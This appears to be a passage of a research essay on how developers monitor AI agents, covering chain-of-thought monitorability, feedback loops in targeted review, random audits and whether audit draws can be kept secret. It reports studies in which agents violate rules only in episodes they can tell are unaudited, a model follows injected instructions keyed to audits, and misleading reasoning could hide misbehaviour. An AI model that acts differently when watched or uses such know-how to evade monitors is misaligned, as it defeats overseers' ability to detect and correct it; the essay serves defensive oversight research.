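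Keeping to the policy has proved difficult. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded models' reasoning during training. It investigated and concluded that the grading was unlikely to have done much damage to monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* largely agrees. The reviewer writes that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that the incident would otherwise have caused.

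Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' chain of thought more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. The post points out that misleading reasoning could hide misbehaviour or make a deliberate act look like an accident. The damage could also carry over to later models, because developers may use one model's reasoning to start training the next. Anthropic's safety case relied little on readable reasoning, so the lapses weakened it less than they otherwise would have.

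The benefit of the policy may shrink over time even if developers follow it perfectly. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better base models and some design changes improve what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also increase a model's control over what it writes. These measures are indirect, but OpenAI concludes from them that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. Developers would then give up as much to follow the policy but learn less from monitoring.

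Developers might strengthen the signal by rewarding informative reasoning without asking a monitor whether it looks suspicious. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a final stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning carries more information about its output. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitoring improved for all three. One of these models had been trained against a monitor, which had made it harder to monitor, so some of the damage from such training may be reversible. Still, reasoning can be a good guide to what a model will do without revealing why, and a reviewer sometimes needs to know both.

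## Whether a score is distorted by its own results

Developers improve a monitor by training it on past violations, and most of the violations they know about are ones the monitor flagged. If reviewers look mainly where scores are high, they will find violations mainly there, and developers will train the next version of the monitor on those violations. Harcourt warned of a similar loop in policing and called it a ratchet.

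### How the ratchet works

Suppose two classes of agent action are the same size, and 6% of actions in class A and 4% in class B are violations. Reviewers check 10,000 actions per round, split evenly between the classes in the first round. In each later round, the developer sets each class's share of the reviews equal to its share of the violations found in the previous round.

| Round | Share of reviews on A | Violations found in A | Violations found in B | A's share of finds |
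|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 300 | 200 | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 360 | 160 | 69% |
| 3 | 69% | 415 | 123 | 77% |
| 4 | 77% | 463 | 91 | 84% |
| 5 | 84% | 501 | 66 | 88% |

Class A accounts for 60% of violations throughout, but its share of reviews keeps growing. Each round multiplies the ratio of A reviews to B reviews by 6/4, so class B eventually gets almost no reviews. Reviewers also find more violations in total, rising from 500 to 567, so a manager would probably think the system was improving.

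Diggit Magazine's *The irrationality of ethnic profiling* summarises Harcourt's example of a city of a million people, where a minority of 200,000 offends at a rate of 8% and everyone else at 6%. If police search 10,000 people at random, they catch 640 offenders, a quarter of them from the minority. If they direct 4,000 of those searches at the minority, they catch 680, 47% of them from the minority. The minority's share rises even if police read the data correctly. The ratchet starts when they treat the 47% as a measure of how much crime the minority commits and use it to justify still more searches.

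### Margalioth's reply and its limit

Margalioth thinks only an obvious logical mistake could produce the ratchet. In *Looking at Prediction from an Economics Perspective*, he objects that Harcourt's argument assumes searches deter nobody. If that were true, police should search only the higher-offending group from the start, rather than increase the targeting gradually. In the example, 10,000 reviews of class A would find 600 violations straight away, more than any round in the table.

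The developer can calculate each class's violation rate from the first round by dividing the violations found by the number of reviews. Reviewers found 300 violations in 5,000 reviews of class A (6%) and 200 in 5,000 reviews of class B (4%). The rates are the same in the fifth round, when reviewers made 8,351 reviews of A and 1,649 of B, so the developer can see that neither class has changed.

According to Barnes, Harcourt later acknowledged in *A Reader's Companion to Against Prediction* (2008) that the ratchet is inconsistent with rational behaviour, because offenders and police would adjust to each other as they do in the Maryland model. Barnes concludes that police can fix the problem by allowing for the bias in their data or, better, by collecting an unbiased sample.

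But a class that nobody reviews has no hit rate. If every review goes to class A, class B's violation rate could double to 8%, making it the better place to look, and the developer wouldn't find out. A small number of reviews doesn't help much when violations are rare. If one action in 10,000 is a violation, about 90% of random samples of 1,000 actions will contain none.

A hit rate can also mislead when reviewers choose the most suspicious actions within a class, because it then describes only those actions, not the whole class. Harcourt similarly objects that American police records don't show natural offending rates. Dividing finds by reviews therefore gives the right rate for every class only if reviewers check some actions in each class and choose them at random.

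### Simulated patrols in Oakland

Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested whether forecasting software could fall into this loop. In *To predict and serve?* (2016), they applied PredPol's published formula, which was adapted from earthquake forecasting, to drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's.

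The estimates suggested that people used drugs at roughly the same rate across Oakland, but police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. Even before any feedback began, a formula using those records would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

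Lum and Isaac then simulated the feedback. They assumed that officers would record 20% more crime wherever the formula sent them, and added the extra crimes to the data for the following days. The formula predicted with increasing confidence that most crime would be in the places it had already chosen.

The 20% is an assumption, and as The Markup (2021) points out, the study didn't use actual predictions made for a police force. PredPol's founders later reported, using Los Angeles data, that arrest rates for people of colour were about the same whether the software or human analysts picked the locations. This is reasonable evidence against the claim that software is worse than people, but it doesn't rule out the loop, because analysts may learn from the same skewed records.

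PredPol also told Mic (*Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*) that it does not predict drug crime because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. This is a good reason to doubt that the Oakland result describes PredPol's customers. It also supports the main point, because the company was avoiding data that depend heavily on where officers choose to look.

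*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out the mathematics of these loops. In its simplest model, one officer covers two areas, and an urn contains one ball for each recorded crime, with a different colour for each area. Every day the officer draws a ball, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. If the visit turns up a crime, the officer adds another ball of that colour.

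If the urn holds a balls for area A and b for area B, and a visit finds a crime with probability p in A and q in B, then

chance that the next new ball is for A = ap / (ap + bq)

Whenever p is larger than q, this is larger than A's current share of the balls, so the share tends to rise. Ensign and colleagues show that the officer ends up spending all their time in the area with more crime, even if the rates are as close as 11% and 10%. If the rates are equal, the long-run split depends on luck and on the balls in the urn at the start. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely.

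Crimes that residents report reduce the distortion, because they enter the records wherever the officer goes. For crime rates of 6% and 4%, with reported crimes and those the officer finds weighted equally, the model's equations give the first area a long-run share of about 65%. That is far better than 100%, but still above the correct 60%. The calculation also assumes, optimistically, that residents report crime at its true rate in both areas.

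Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the distortion by discarding finds in proportion to how often officers visit an area. If police spend 90% of their time in one area and 10% in another, they discard 90% of the crimes they find in the first and 10% of those they find in the second. In the fourth round of the review example, 77% of reviews went to class A. The developer would keep 23% of class A's 463 finds, or about 106, and 77% of class B's 91, or about 70. Class A's share of the remaining finds is then 60% again.

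The correction changes only the data that go into a forecast, so a police force could use it without access to the software's workings. Ensign and colleagues tried it on PredPol's formula with the Oakland data. The corrected forecasts were still noisy but stayed around the correct split between areas, whereas the uncorrected ones fluctuated wildly and didn't settle there.

### Weighting each find by its chance of review

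Throwing away more than three-quarters of the finds in the most-checked class is wasteful. Inverse-probability weighting makes the same correction while keeping every find. Each violation counts as 1 divided by the chance that reviewers would check it:

estimated violations = sum of 1 / (chance of review), over all violations found

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 file transfers and 10,000 web searches. Reviewers check a random half of the transfers and a random 5% of the searches.

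| | Chance of review | Violations found | Weight per find | Estimated violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File transfers | 50% | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Web searches | 5% | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Total | | 40 | | 260 |

File transfers account for three-quarters of the finds but less than a quarter of the estimated violations. A violation with a 5% chance of review counts as 20 if it is reviewed and as zero otherwise, so on average it counts as one. This makes the estimate unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many samples.

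Any single estimate can still be well off, since one more find among the web searches would add 20 to the total. The standard error is about 62, so the true number could easily be anywhere from 140 to 380. Reviewers also need to know each action's chance of review, which they do if a computer made the draw but not if someone picked actions by judgement. If a class of actions had no chance of review, it has no finds to weight.

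### A checker who reads the data correctly

The ratchet and the urn both depend on misreading data. *Predictive Enforcement* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2024; model revised August 2026) instead studies a checker who draws the right conclusion from every result, and finds that even this checker can gain nothing from the data.

In the model, a class of actions switches unpredictably between a risky state and a safe one. For example, someone might discover a loophole that later gets patched. Violations happen only in the risky state, and the checker can't observe the state directly. Finding a violation proves the class is risky at that moment. A run of clean checks lowers the estimated chance that it is risky. If checking stops, the estimate drifts back towards its long-run average, because the class may have changed since the last check.

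Suppose that each state lasts a week on average and that a risky class produces four violations a week. An unchecked violation does $1,000 of damage, and checking everything costs $1,500 a week. If p is the chance that the class is risky and y is the share of actions checked, then while checks find nothing,

weekly change in p = (1 − p) − p − 4p(1 − p)y

The first two terms represent the natural switching between states, which pulls p towards 50%. The last term represents what the checker learns from clean checks, and it is zero when y is zero.

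Che and colleagues compare three policies:

- A static policy ignores past results. It always puts the risk at 50%, so it expects $2,000 of damage a week without checks. Since that is more than $1,500, it checks everything.
- A short-sighted policy uses past results but checks only when doing so is worthwhile immediately. That requires 4,000 × p to exceed 1,500, so it checks everything while p is above 37.5%.
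- An optimal policy also counts the value of what a check will teach the checker about later weeks.

Under the short-sighted policy, a run of clean checks brings p down to 37.5%. If checking then stopped, p would rise and checking would become worthwhile again. The policy therefore holds p at 37.5% by checking about 27% of actions until it next finds a violation. At that rate, checks cost $400 a week and unchecked violations cost $1,100, for a total of $1,500, the same as under the static policy.

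The two totals match whatever figures are used. At the cutoff, a check costs as much as the damage it prevents, so skipping it saves nothing. If p fell further, skipping checks would save money, and the data would be worth having. But p can fall further only if the checker keeps checking, which the short-sighted policy won't do.

A forward-looking checker might keep checking everything until p reached 30%, then check about 48% of actions. In this example, that would cost about $1,420 a week on average, close to the lowest possible for a patient checker. This saves only about 5%, so exploring can have modest value when agents don't react to it.

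The difference matters more when checks are expensive. If checking everything cost $2,200 a week, the short-sighted checker would eventually stop checking, never find another violation, and lose $2,000 a week from then on. A checker who reviewed about 10% of actions during quiet periods, and everything for a while after finding a violation, would lose about $1,890 a week.

Che and colleagues also consider violations that are discovered without checks, for instance because a victim complains. The short-sighted policy can then do better than one that ignores the data, since p can fall even when nobody is checking. Reports from users and staff could reveal violations to a developer in the same way.

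Learning also affects deterrence. Suppose agents break a rule only if they expect too few checks, and the checker can't commit to a rate in advance. The static and short-sighted policies again perform equally well, and heavier penalties fail to reduce violations under either one, as in the inspection game. The optimal policy leads to fewer violations because the checker learns something even from a check that finds nothing. The checker therefore has a reason to keep checking when violations are rarely found, and agents who expect this break the rule less often. The wish to learn partly substitutes for a formal commitment, but only while agents can't see the checker's data.

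The earlier version of the paper adds an interpretation close to Harcourt's concern. Police may be dividing patrols between a neighbourhood with a known high crime rate and one whose crime rate is uncertain. Short-sighted police check the uncertain neighbourhood too little and so patrol the known one too much, even if their forecast is unbiased.

These results come from a model in which the checker knows how often the risk changes and a check never misses a violation. A developer knows much less, so the exact cutoffs are of little practical use, and the model is more helpful as a guide to priorities. When there are several classes, Che and colleagues suggest giving each a score that includes the value of learning about it. The score tends to fall as clean checks accumulate, may rise while the class goes unchecked, and jumps when a check finds a violation.

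### Random audits at the US tax authority

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, has kept its main audit score out of this loop by running two kinds of audit, which *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes. Operational audits go mostly to tax returns that look likely to need a large correction. Research audits go to about 15,000 returns a year, drawn at random within groups based on income and tax credits.

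The IRS scores returns for many operational audits with the Discriminant Function, a statistical formula fitted only to the research audits. Results from operational audits don't enter the formula, so a group can't get a higher score just because auditors have examined it more. The IRS also uses the research audits to discover new kinds of evasion and to estimate the tax gap, the nearly half a trillion dollars that people owe but don't pay on time.

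Research audits are unpopular because they examine a return almost line by line, and many of the people audited have done nothing wrong. The IRS has been doing fewer of them and is under pressure to cut the number further. It also has fewer staff for audits of any kind. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections* reports that the agency lost about 27% of its examination and collection staff between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, and started 30% fewer audits of individuals.

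Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, looked for a way to make the same audits serve both purposes. Their method, adaptive bin sampling, works in five steps:

1. A model predicts how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would find.
2. The method sorts returns into bins with similar predictions.
3. It gives bins with higher predictions a higher chance of selection, with an optional minimum chance for every bin.
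4. It draws a bin using those chances, then picks a return from it at random, and repeats until it has used up the audit budget.
5. After the audits, it estimates the total unpaid tax by inverse-probability weighting.

The researchers tested this on research audits from 2006 to 2014. Since the IRS had already audited those returns, they knew what each method would have found. Each method could select 600 returns a year from more than 10,000, and all of them selected at random for the first two years. In the table, bias is the average error in the estimate of average unpaid tax over 20 runs, and spread is the standard deviation of that estimate across runs.

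| Method | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All audits at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Always the highest predictions | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some at random | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

All three targeted methods found more than three times as much tax as random audits, and the differences among the three could be due to chance. Revenue did not collapse when a method always chose the highest predictions, though the ratchet might suggest it would. Henderson and colleagues think this is because the predictions were imperfect and the returns varied from year to year, so the method kept selecting new kinds of case by accident. Always choosing the highest predictions did, however, distort the estimate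 of total unpaid tax.

Adaptive bin sampling almost eliminated the bias, but its individual estimates were less reliable. Counting both bias and spread, they were typically off by about 25%, compared with about 10% for the method that added some random audits. A developer who wanted the best guess for one month might therefore prefer the random-audit method, despite its bias. Over many months, though, the errors in unbiased estimates tend to cancel, while a bias persists and can change size without anyone noticing.

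The test assumes that taxpayers don't react to how the IRS chooses audits. It was also possible only because the IRS had already paid for years of random audits, which provided both the starting data and the right answers.

The IRS now uses AI to choose some audits. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office, the agency had piloted a new AI selection method without documenting its key components. In *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection*, TIGTA, the Treasury's tax watchdog, has since told the IRS to check whether its selection models deliver the expected benefits and to correct any drift. The IRS could also feed audit results back into its models. Henderson and colleagues found that adding non-random audits to the training data improved selection. But if the IRS stopped running random audits at the same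 time, the score would depend on results from audits selected using earlier scores.

Results from targeted audits alone can be hard to interpret. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *The IRS Is Missing the Biggest Offenders* describes a model that picked business partnerships for audit. Of the 36 audits that had closed by the end of 2025, 33 led to no change. That share may overstate how often the model picked badly, because 43 other audits were still open and audits that find nothing may well close sooner. Without a random sample of partnerships, it is also unclear what hit rate the IRS should have expected.

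### Monitors that learn from their own flags

An AI monitor could develop the same problem through retraining, although this is an inference from tax and policing that the sources above don't test on AI agents. In the first worked example, with a million actions a day, the monitor flags 90 violations each day and misses ten among about 990,000 unflagged actions. After 30 days, reviewers have confirmed 2,700 violations, all of which the monitor had already flagged.

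Suppose the developer trains the next version on those cases and labels all unflagged actions as innocent. The training data then contain 300 mislabeled violations, so the new monitor learns to ignore what the old one missed. It would still do very well on a test built from the same records.

Reviewing a random share of unflagged actions breaks the feedback loop. At OpenAI's 5% rate, about 49,500 reviews a day would find about 15 missed violations in 30 days, on average. Each one represents 20 because only one in 20 unflagged actions is reviewed, so the estimate is 300 missed violations, with a plausible range of about 150 to 450. The monitor caught 2,700, so its detection rate would be between about 86% and 95%.

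The 15 finds are also useful for training. Without weights, they would make up about 0.5% of the known violations, and the new monitor might barely learn from them. If each counts 20 times, they make up 10%, which is their true share. With so few examples, though, the monitor could learn accidental details of those cases. It would help to find out what they have in common and collect more examples of the same kind.

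The sample can also show a change. If agents' habits shifted so that missed violations rose from ten a day to 50, reviewers would find about 17 or 18 in a week instead of three or four, which would be hard to overlook. A rise from ten to 20 would be harder to see. Reviewers would expect to find seven in a week, but even at the old rate they would find seven or more by chance about one week in 15. After a month, they would expect to have found 30 instead of 15, and the change would be clear.

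A sample of this size has a 95% chance of missing a single catastrophic action. Even a day with no finds is consistent with nearly 60 missed violations. Fifteen finds a month are too few to compare violation rates across 20 kinds of action. The sample measures how often agents break rules under the current review plan, so it isn't enough by itself to predict how they would respond to a different one.

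The estimate also depends on the reviewers. If they recognise only half of the violations they see, the estimate will be half what it should be. False alarms could distort it even more. A reviewer who wrongly judges one innocent action in 10,000 to be a violation would produce about five false finds a day, ten times the number of real ones. Someone therefore has to confirm each find with better evidence before it enters the estimate or the training data.

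A developer could find more missed violations with the same number of reviews by weighting the lottery, as Henderson and colleagues do. Suppose half of the missed violations are among the 5% of unflagged actions with the highest scores. If reviewers draw half of their sample from that group, they check 50% of it and about 2.6% of the other unflagged actions. They would find about 2.6 missed violations a day instead of 0.5, and the estimate of the total would be as precise as with an even 5% sample. But if all ten missed violations had low scores, reviewers would find only about one every four days, and the estimate would be about 40% less precise than with the even sample.

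## Whether the choice of what to check can be kept secret

A random sample of unflagged actions gives a fair estimate of missed violations only if agents can't tell which actions are in the sample. Agents might also know other things about the checks, and some of that knowledge does much less damage. A developer has three separate secrets to consider:

- The scoring rule determines which actions look suspicious.
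- The rate of review is the chance that reviewers will check an action with a given score.
- The draw decides whether they check this particular action.

Random checking still works when an agent knows the scoring rule and the rate. If reviewers pick 5% of all actions at random, each action has a 5% chance of review, whatever the agent does. In the inspection game, a checking rate high enough to deter violations works best when the agent knows the rate. But an agent that knows in advance which actions will be picked can confine its violations to the other 95%.

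Plans that use suspicion scores depend more on keeping the rule secret. The two-class example compared three ways to divide 50,000 reviews among a million actions. If an agent knows the rule and the rates, and can make any violation look ordinary, the chance that a violation is reviewed is zero when every review goes to the suspicious class, 3.7% under the weighted plan, and 5% under an even rate. None of these reaches the 10% needed for deterrence in the inspection game, but the weighted plan and the even rate would still catch some violations.

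### What airline passengers could learn about a secret profile

In 1999 the US Federal Aviation Administration began using a program called CAPS to choose airline passengers for closer screening. CAPS compared each passenger's data with a secret profile and flagged the highest-scoring passengers on each flight, plus a few people at random. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002), a paper for a course at MIT, argues that keeping the profile secret achieved little, because passengers could see when staff had singled them out.

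A score based on a passenger's history tends to stay the same from one trip to the next, so a passenger whom staff repeatedly let through can infer that their score is low without knowing how the program calculates it. This helps a group more than an individual, because the group needs only one member with a low score. If passengers are instead selected at random on each trip, they can't learn their chances from past trips, because someone who has avoided selection ten times is as likely as everyone else to be selected on the eleventh.

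Suppose staff have time to screen 8% of passengers closely. They could choose all 8% at random, or choose 6% by profile and 2% at random. In Chakrabarti and Strauss's model, close screening catches an armed attacker 75% of the time and ordinary screening 25% of the time. If c is the chance that the profile flags the attacker, then under the mixed plan

chance of catching the attacker = 0.75 × (0.02 + c) + 0.25 × (0.98 − c)

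| Plan | Chance of catching the attacker |
|---|---|
| All 8% at random | 29% |
| Profile flags the attacker 30% of the time | 41% |
| Profile flags the attacker 6% of the time | 29% |
| Attacker knows the profile will not flag them | 26% |

The 30% is an invented figure for an effective profile. At that level, the chance of catching an attacker rises by 12 percentage points with the profile, but falls by three if the attacker has learned their own status. The loss is small partly because ordinary screening accounts for most of the detection in this model, and Chakrabarti and Strauss say they chose the 75% and 25% arbitrarily. They also simulated attackers who had already made several trips. After a few trips without a flag, the profile did worse than random selection, and greater accuracy made little difference.

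Their conclusion that any screening system of this kind is less secure than a random one is too strong, because the argument requires a stable score, visible checks and a risk-free way to test the system (in the model, nobody arrests an attacker who travels unarmed). For AI agents, the checks are often invisible. If reviewers read a transcript after the job ends and take no action, the agent learns nothing about its score. It learns more when a monitor blocks an action or stops a job, especially if it keeps a memory between tasks. A developer can therefore make a score useful for longer by keeping routine reviews silent.

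Keeping the choice of what to check secret doesn't entirely remove the problem. Shalizi points out that Harcourt's argument, which is related to the one in *Carnival Booth*, doesn't require deliberate testing or coordination, only some sensitivity to the risk of getting caught.

### Cleaner air on the days that count

US air pollution rules offer a test of what happens when the choice of what to check is public. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) measures small particles in the air at more than 1,200 sites. Many sites sample only one day in six, which costs about $21,000 a year instead of $41,000 for daily sampling. The EPA chose a regular cycle because a random schedule would have been more expensive to run, and it publishes each year's dates in advance.

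*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare air pollution on days when monitors were on and off. Around sites monitored every sixth day, particulate pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, a gap about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent readings were close to the legal limit, and almost vanished when the same county's air had recently been good. Zou found no gap at sites that sampled every day, and the gap disappeared after a monitor was retired. It is hard to think of another cause that would follow a six-day cycle and stop when the monitor did.

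Local governments may have helped produce the gap. A county that exceeds the limit faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal highway money. On monitored days, officials in 346 cities and metropolitan areas were 10% more likely to issue a public warning asking residents to pollute less. Keeping the dates secret would have been difficult, because people have to collect the samples by hand and the EPA gives the calendar to the states, which face the penalties themselves.

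The gap arose because polluters knew which days the EPA would check, not because the rate of one day in six was published. If the EPA had drawn the same number of days at random and kept them secret, polluters would have had no reason to treat one day differently from another.

Zou used the retirement of monitors to show that the calendar did some good, since pollution had fallen on monitored days rather than moving to the rest of the week. But the official readings came only from the cleaner days. If the ground readings followed the satellite's, a 7% gap would make a county's average look nearly 6% lower than it was, just when the county was most at risk of breaking the limit.

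### When it pays to announce the check

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) examines when an authority should announce what it will check, mainly in the context of school exams. Students who find learning difficult do better if teachers tell them exactly what the exam will cover, while more able students learn more when the requirements are vague. Lazear compares the first case to police announcing where they will be because detecting speeding is expensive.

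Suppose police can watch ten miles of a 100-mile road. A driver gains 1 for each mile they speed on, and pays a fine for each of those miles that police are watching.

| | Fine of 5 | Fine of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Average fine per mile if the location is secret | 0.5 | 2 |
| Miles without speeding if the location is secret | 0 | 100 |
| Miles without speeding if police announce the location | 10 | 10 |

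If the fine is high enough, secrecy makes drivers obey the limit on the whole road, and announcing where the checks are would lose most of that effect. With the lower fine, secret checks are too thinly spread to deter anyone, and police do better by announcing which ten miles they will check. A developer with too few reviews to deter violations everywhere is like the police with the lower fine. Announcing that reviewers will check every export from the customer database could protect the database even if it deterred nothing else.

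In the crackdowns that Eeckhout and colleagues studied, police compromise by announcing which group they will check more often but keeping the individual draws secret. The checks can then still measure how often people in the group offend. Fully announced checks can't, because they show only how people behave when they know that someone is checking.

### The condition for an honest estimate

Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026), in *Blindfold*, work out what a developer must hide from an agent to estimate its violation rate from random audits. They assume that the agent knows the audit rate and the rule for choosing audits, so the only secret is the random draw that determines what gets audited. Nothing the agent sees before it commits to an action may depend on that draw. If this condition holds, weighting each violation found according to its chance of review gives an estimate that is correct on average,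 however the agent behaves. If it fails, some agent could make the estimate wrong.

Zhu and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which a constructed agent was told whether each episode (one complete task) would be audited. They ran 500 episodes and audited 20% of them. The agent attempted violations in 79.2% of episodes, all of them unaudited. The violation rate estimated from the audits was 0.0%, and the upper end of its 95% confidence range was 6.1%.

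The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Let ε be the share of episodes that the developer audits, μ₁ the violation rate in audited episodes and μ₀ the rate in the others. Then

true rate = εμ₁ + (1 − ε)μ₀

The audits can reveal only μ₁, so on average the estimate falls short by

bias = (1 − ε)(μ₀ − μ₁)

The worst-case bias depends on how much the agent can learn about the draw. If D measures how well the agent's observations distinguish audited from unaudited episodes (from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly), the bias is at most (1 − ε)D. The simulated agent could distinguish them perfectly and made full use of this, which gives a bias of about 0.8.

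More audits reduce the bias only slowly. The table gives the formula's results for an agent like the simulated one and for a real model that Zhu and colleagues tested, for which μ₀ − μ₁ was 0.075.

| Audit rate | Constructed agent: true rate | Constructed agent: audit estimate | Real model: bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 0% | 7.1 points |
| 20% | 80% | 0% | 6.0 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 3.8 points |
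| 95% | 5% | 0% | 0.4 points |

Even these improvements come only from leaving fewer episodes unaudited. The agent still breaks rules at the same rate in the episodes that remain unaudited.

Extra audits can also make a developer more confident in a wrong answer. Raising the audit rate from 5% to 20% cuts the bias by about a sixth but roughly halves the margin of error, because the sample is four times as large. A margin that was wide enough to include the true rate may then exclude it. In tests based on the real model's behaviour, this increase made the estimate's upper limit unreliable after about 1,600 episodes instead of 4,900.

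### How much a real model exploited a visible draw

The real model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. Zhu and colleagues gave it office tasks in which some of the text it read contained a malicious instruction to commit a violation unless the model could see that the episode was under audit. Over 560 combinations of task and attack, the model completed the violation in 22.1% of episodes when the draw was hidden and 14.6% when it was visible. This gap of 7.5 percentage points is less than a tenth of the constructed agent's.

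That was still enough to spoil the estimate. Zhu and colleagues drew 400 samples of 4,000 episodes from these results, with 20% of episodes under audit. The upper limit was at or above the unaudited violation rate in 99.3% of runs when the audit draw was hidden, but in only 0.7% when it was visible. They also ran 4,000 new episodes with a visible draw, and the upper limit was 19.0%, below the true rate of 20.5%. They chose the analysis for that comparison afterwards, but the direction of the result matches the prediction.

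In these results, the model was following an attacker's instruction about audits, not deciding for itself to behave better under audit. Zhu and colleagues also tried attacks that didn't mention audits, using 136 cases where the model had proved vulnerable. Violations fell from 83% to 76% when the draw was visible, but the difference could be chance given how many comparisons they made. They state that spontaneous exploitation by a real model is not established. Their episodes were also separate, so no agent could learn from one audit how to behave in the next.

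The easiest way to meet the condition is to make the draw after the action is final, as Agarwal and colleagues proposed for answers that their auditor had not flagged. The agent may later learn that reviewers checked the action, but this does no harm if each draw is independent. By contrast, passengers under CAPS could learn from past checks because their scores carried over.

However, a draw made after the action is too late to prevent harm. If the review must come before the action, the developer needs to test whether the agent sees the same thing with and without an audit. Zhu and colleagues found that a monitor they had built failed this test, even though its audits didn't change its replies. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that a draw is secret just because nobody has announced it.

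Even a perfectly secret draw doesn't help with violations that reviewers fail to recognise.

### Agents who know what the checker has found

Past findings can also be worth hiding if the developer uses them to set future checking rates. In the model by Che and colleagues, a checker's wish to learn adds deterrence, but this extra deterrence disappears when agents can see the checker's record of detections.

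The earlier example shows why, with four opportunities a week in a risky class, $1,000 of damage per unchecked violation and a cost of $1,500 a week to check everything. Agents who see every past detection can work out the checker's estimate p of the chance that the class is risky. When p is below 37.5%, they know that nobody is checking and take every opportunity. When it is higher, they take only a share of their opportunities:

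share taken = 1,500 / (4,000 × p)

This is 75% when p is 50% and 37.5% when the checker is certain that the class is risky. At every estimate above the cutoff, the expected damage without checks is $1,500 a week, the same as the cost of checking. Learning more about the risk then doesn't help the checker, because agents have already adjusted to whatever the checker learned. The policy that gives weight to learning has the same expected loss as one that doesn't use the data.

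Che and colleagues assume that the checker can't commit to a rate. A developer that fixes its rates for the next three months can publish last week's detections without revealing anything about next week's checks. A developer that adjusts its rates daily in response to detections has more reason to keep recent results private, but could release them once they no longer affect the rates.

### Whether to publish the rate of review

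Outsiders need to know the rate of review to judge a developer's supervision. A company that reviews half of its agents' actions and one that reviews one in 2,000 can both truthfully say they review their agents' work. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) say that companies should disclose, among other things, what share of the changes to their model-training systems a human expert reviews, and how the expert reviews them. They argue that such figures help outsiders judge how serious an internal accident could become, and give them a record to check the company's later claims against.

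Such a record also makes it harder to quietly cut reviews when they find little. In the inspection game, the temptation to do so undermines deterrence. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) reaches a similar result for audits of whether AI companies have removed people's data from trained models. In its model, hiding the intensity of inspection gives the auditor an informational advantage in enforcing the rules, but announcing it before the company acts is more cost-effective.

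The opposing worry is that models will read the figures too. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that details of safeguards could help a misaligned model evade them. The danger of disclosing only the rate of checks depends on what rate the agent would otherwise expect. In the inspection game, checks deter violations only if the chance of review is above 10%. An agent that expects a 20% chance complies, but if it then reads that the true rate is 5%, it does better to break the rule.

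Keeping the review rate secret helps a developer who checks too little and whose agents overestimate how often they are checked. Even if this worked for a while, it would be a weak basis for supervision, because the agents might learn the true rate some other way and outsiders could not tell that the checks were inadequate. Secrecy probably helps little with agents now in use, since they seem to respond weakly to review rates.

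Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing summaries and giving sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties through secure channels. A developer could handle the three secrets in the same way. It could publish a minimum rate that applies to every class of action, as OpenAI did with its 5% of unflagged actions. A table of rates by class is more sensitive because it shows which kinds of action are reviewed least, so it could go to an auditor with the scoring rule. Nobody outside the checking system needs to know a draw before the action is final. An auditor can examine the draws afterwards and confirm that their frequency matches the published rate.

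Cam's proposal to remove details of oversight from training text would make models less likely to learn the published figures, but an agent with web access could still look them up during a task. A developer that publishes a minimum rate should therefore choose one it is willing to let its agents know.

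## Whether checking everything would remove the choice

A developer that reviewed every action would not need to hide which actions it had randomly picked for review, or how often it picked them. People could never read that much, but AI reviewers are getting cheaper. Apollo Research says that Watcher, a monitoring product it sells, already covers trillions of tokens of agent activity a month (a token is a word or part of a word). If machines can read everything, a developer might no longer need to choose between targeted and random checks.

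### Auditing every action or only some

Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, tested what a developer gains by checking every action. In the full audit, an AI model examined each action before the agent carried it out. In the selective audit, the model examined only the actions that simple rules had picked out as risky, such as sending data outside the company after opening a sensitive file. The model rated each action it examined as benign, suspicious or malicious. One malicious rating or three suspicious ones flagged the whole run (one attempt at a task).

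The rules began as a broad instruction to audit anything that could change files or send information out. The researchers then had the AI model that did the auditing refine the rules and the auditor's instructions by studying earlier mistakes. The final test used 149 recorded runs of office tasks, 81 of them unsafe.

| | Every action | Selective, before refinement | Selective, after refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
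| Unsafe runs detected | 81.5% | 37.0% | 72.8% |
| Safe runs wrongly flagged | 11.8% | 13.2% | 5.9% |
| Audits per run | 8.15 | 6.64 | 2.33 |
| Tokens per run | 47,800 | 34,000 | 14,600 |

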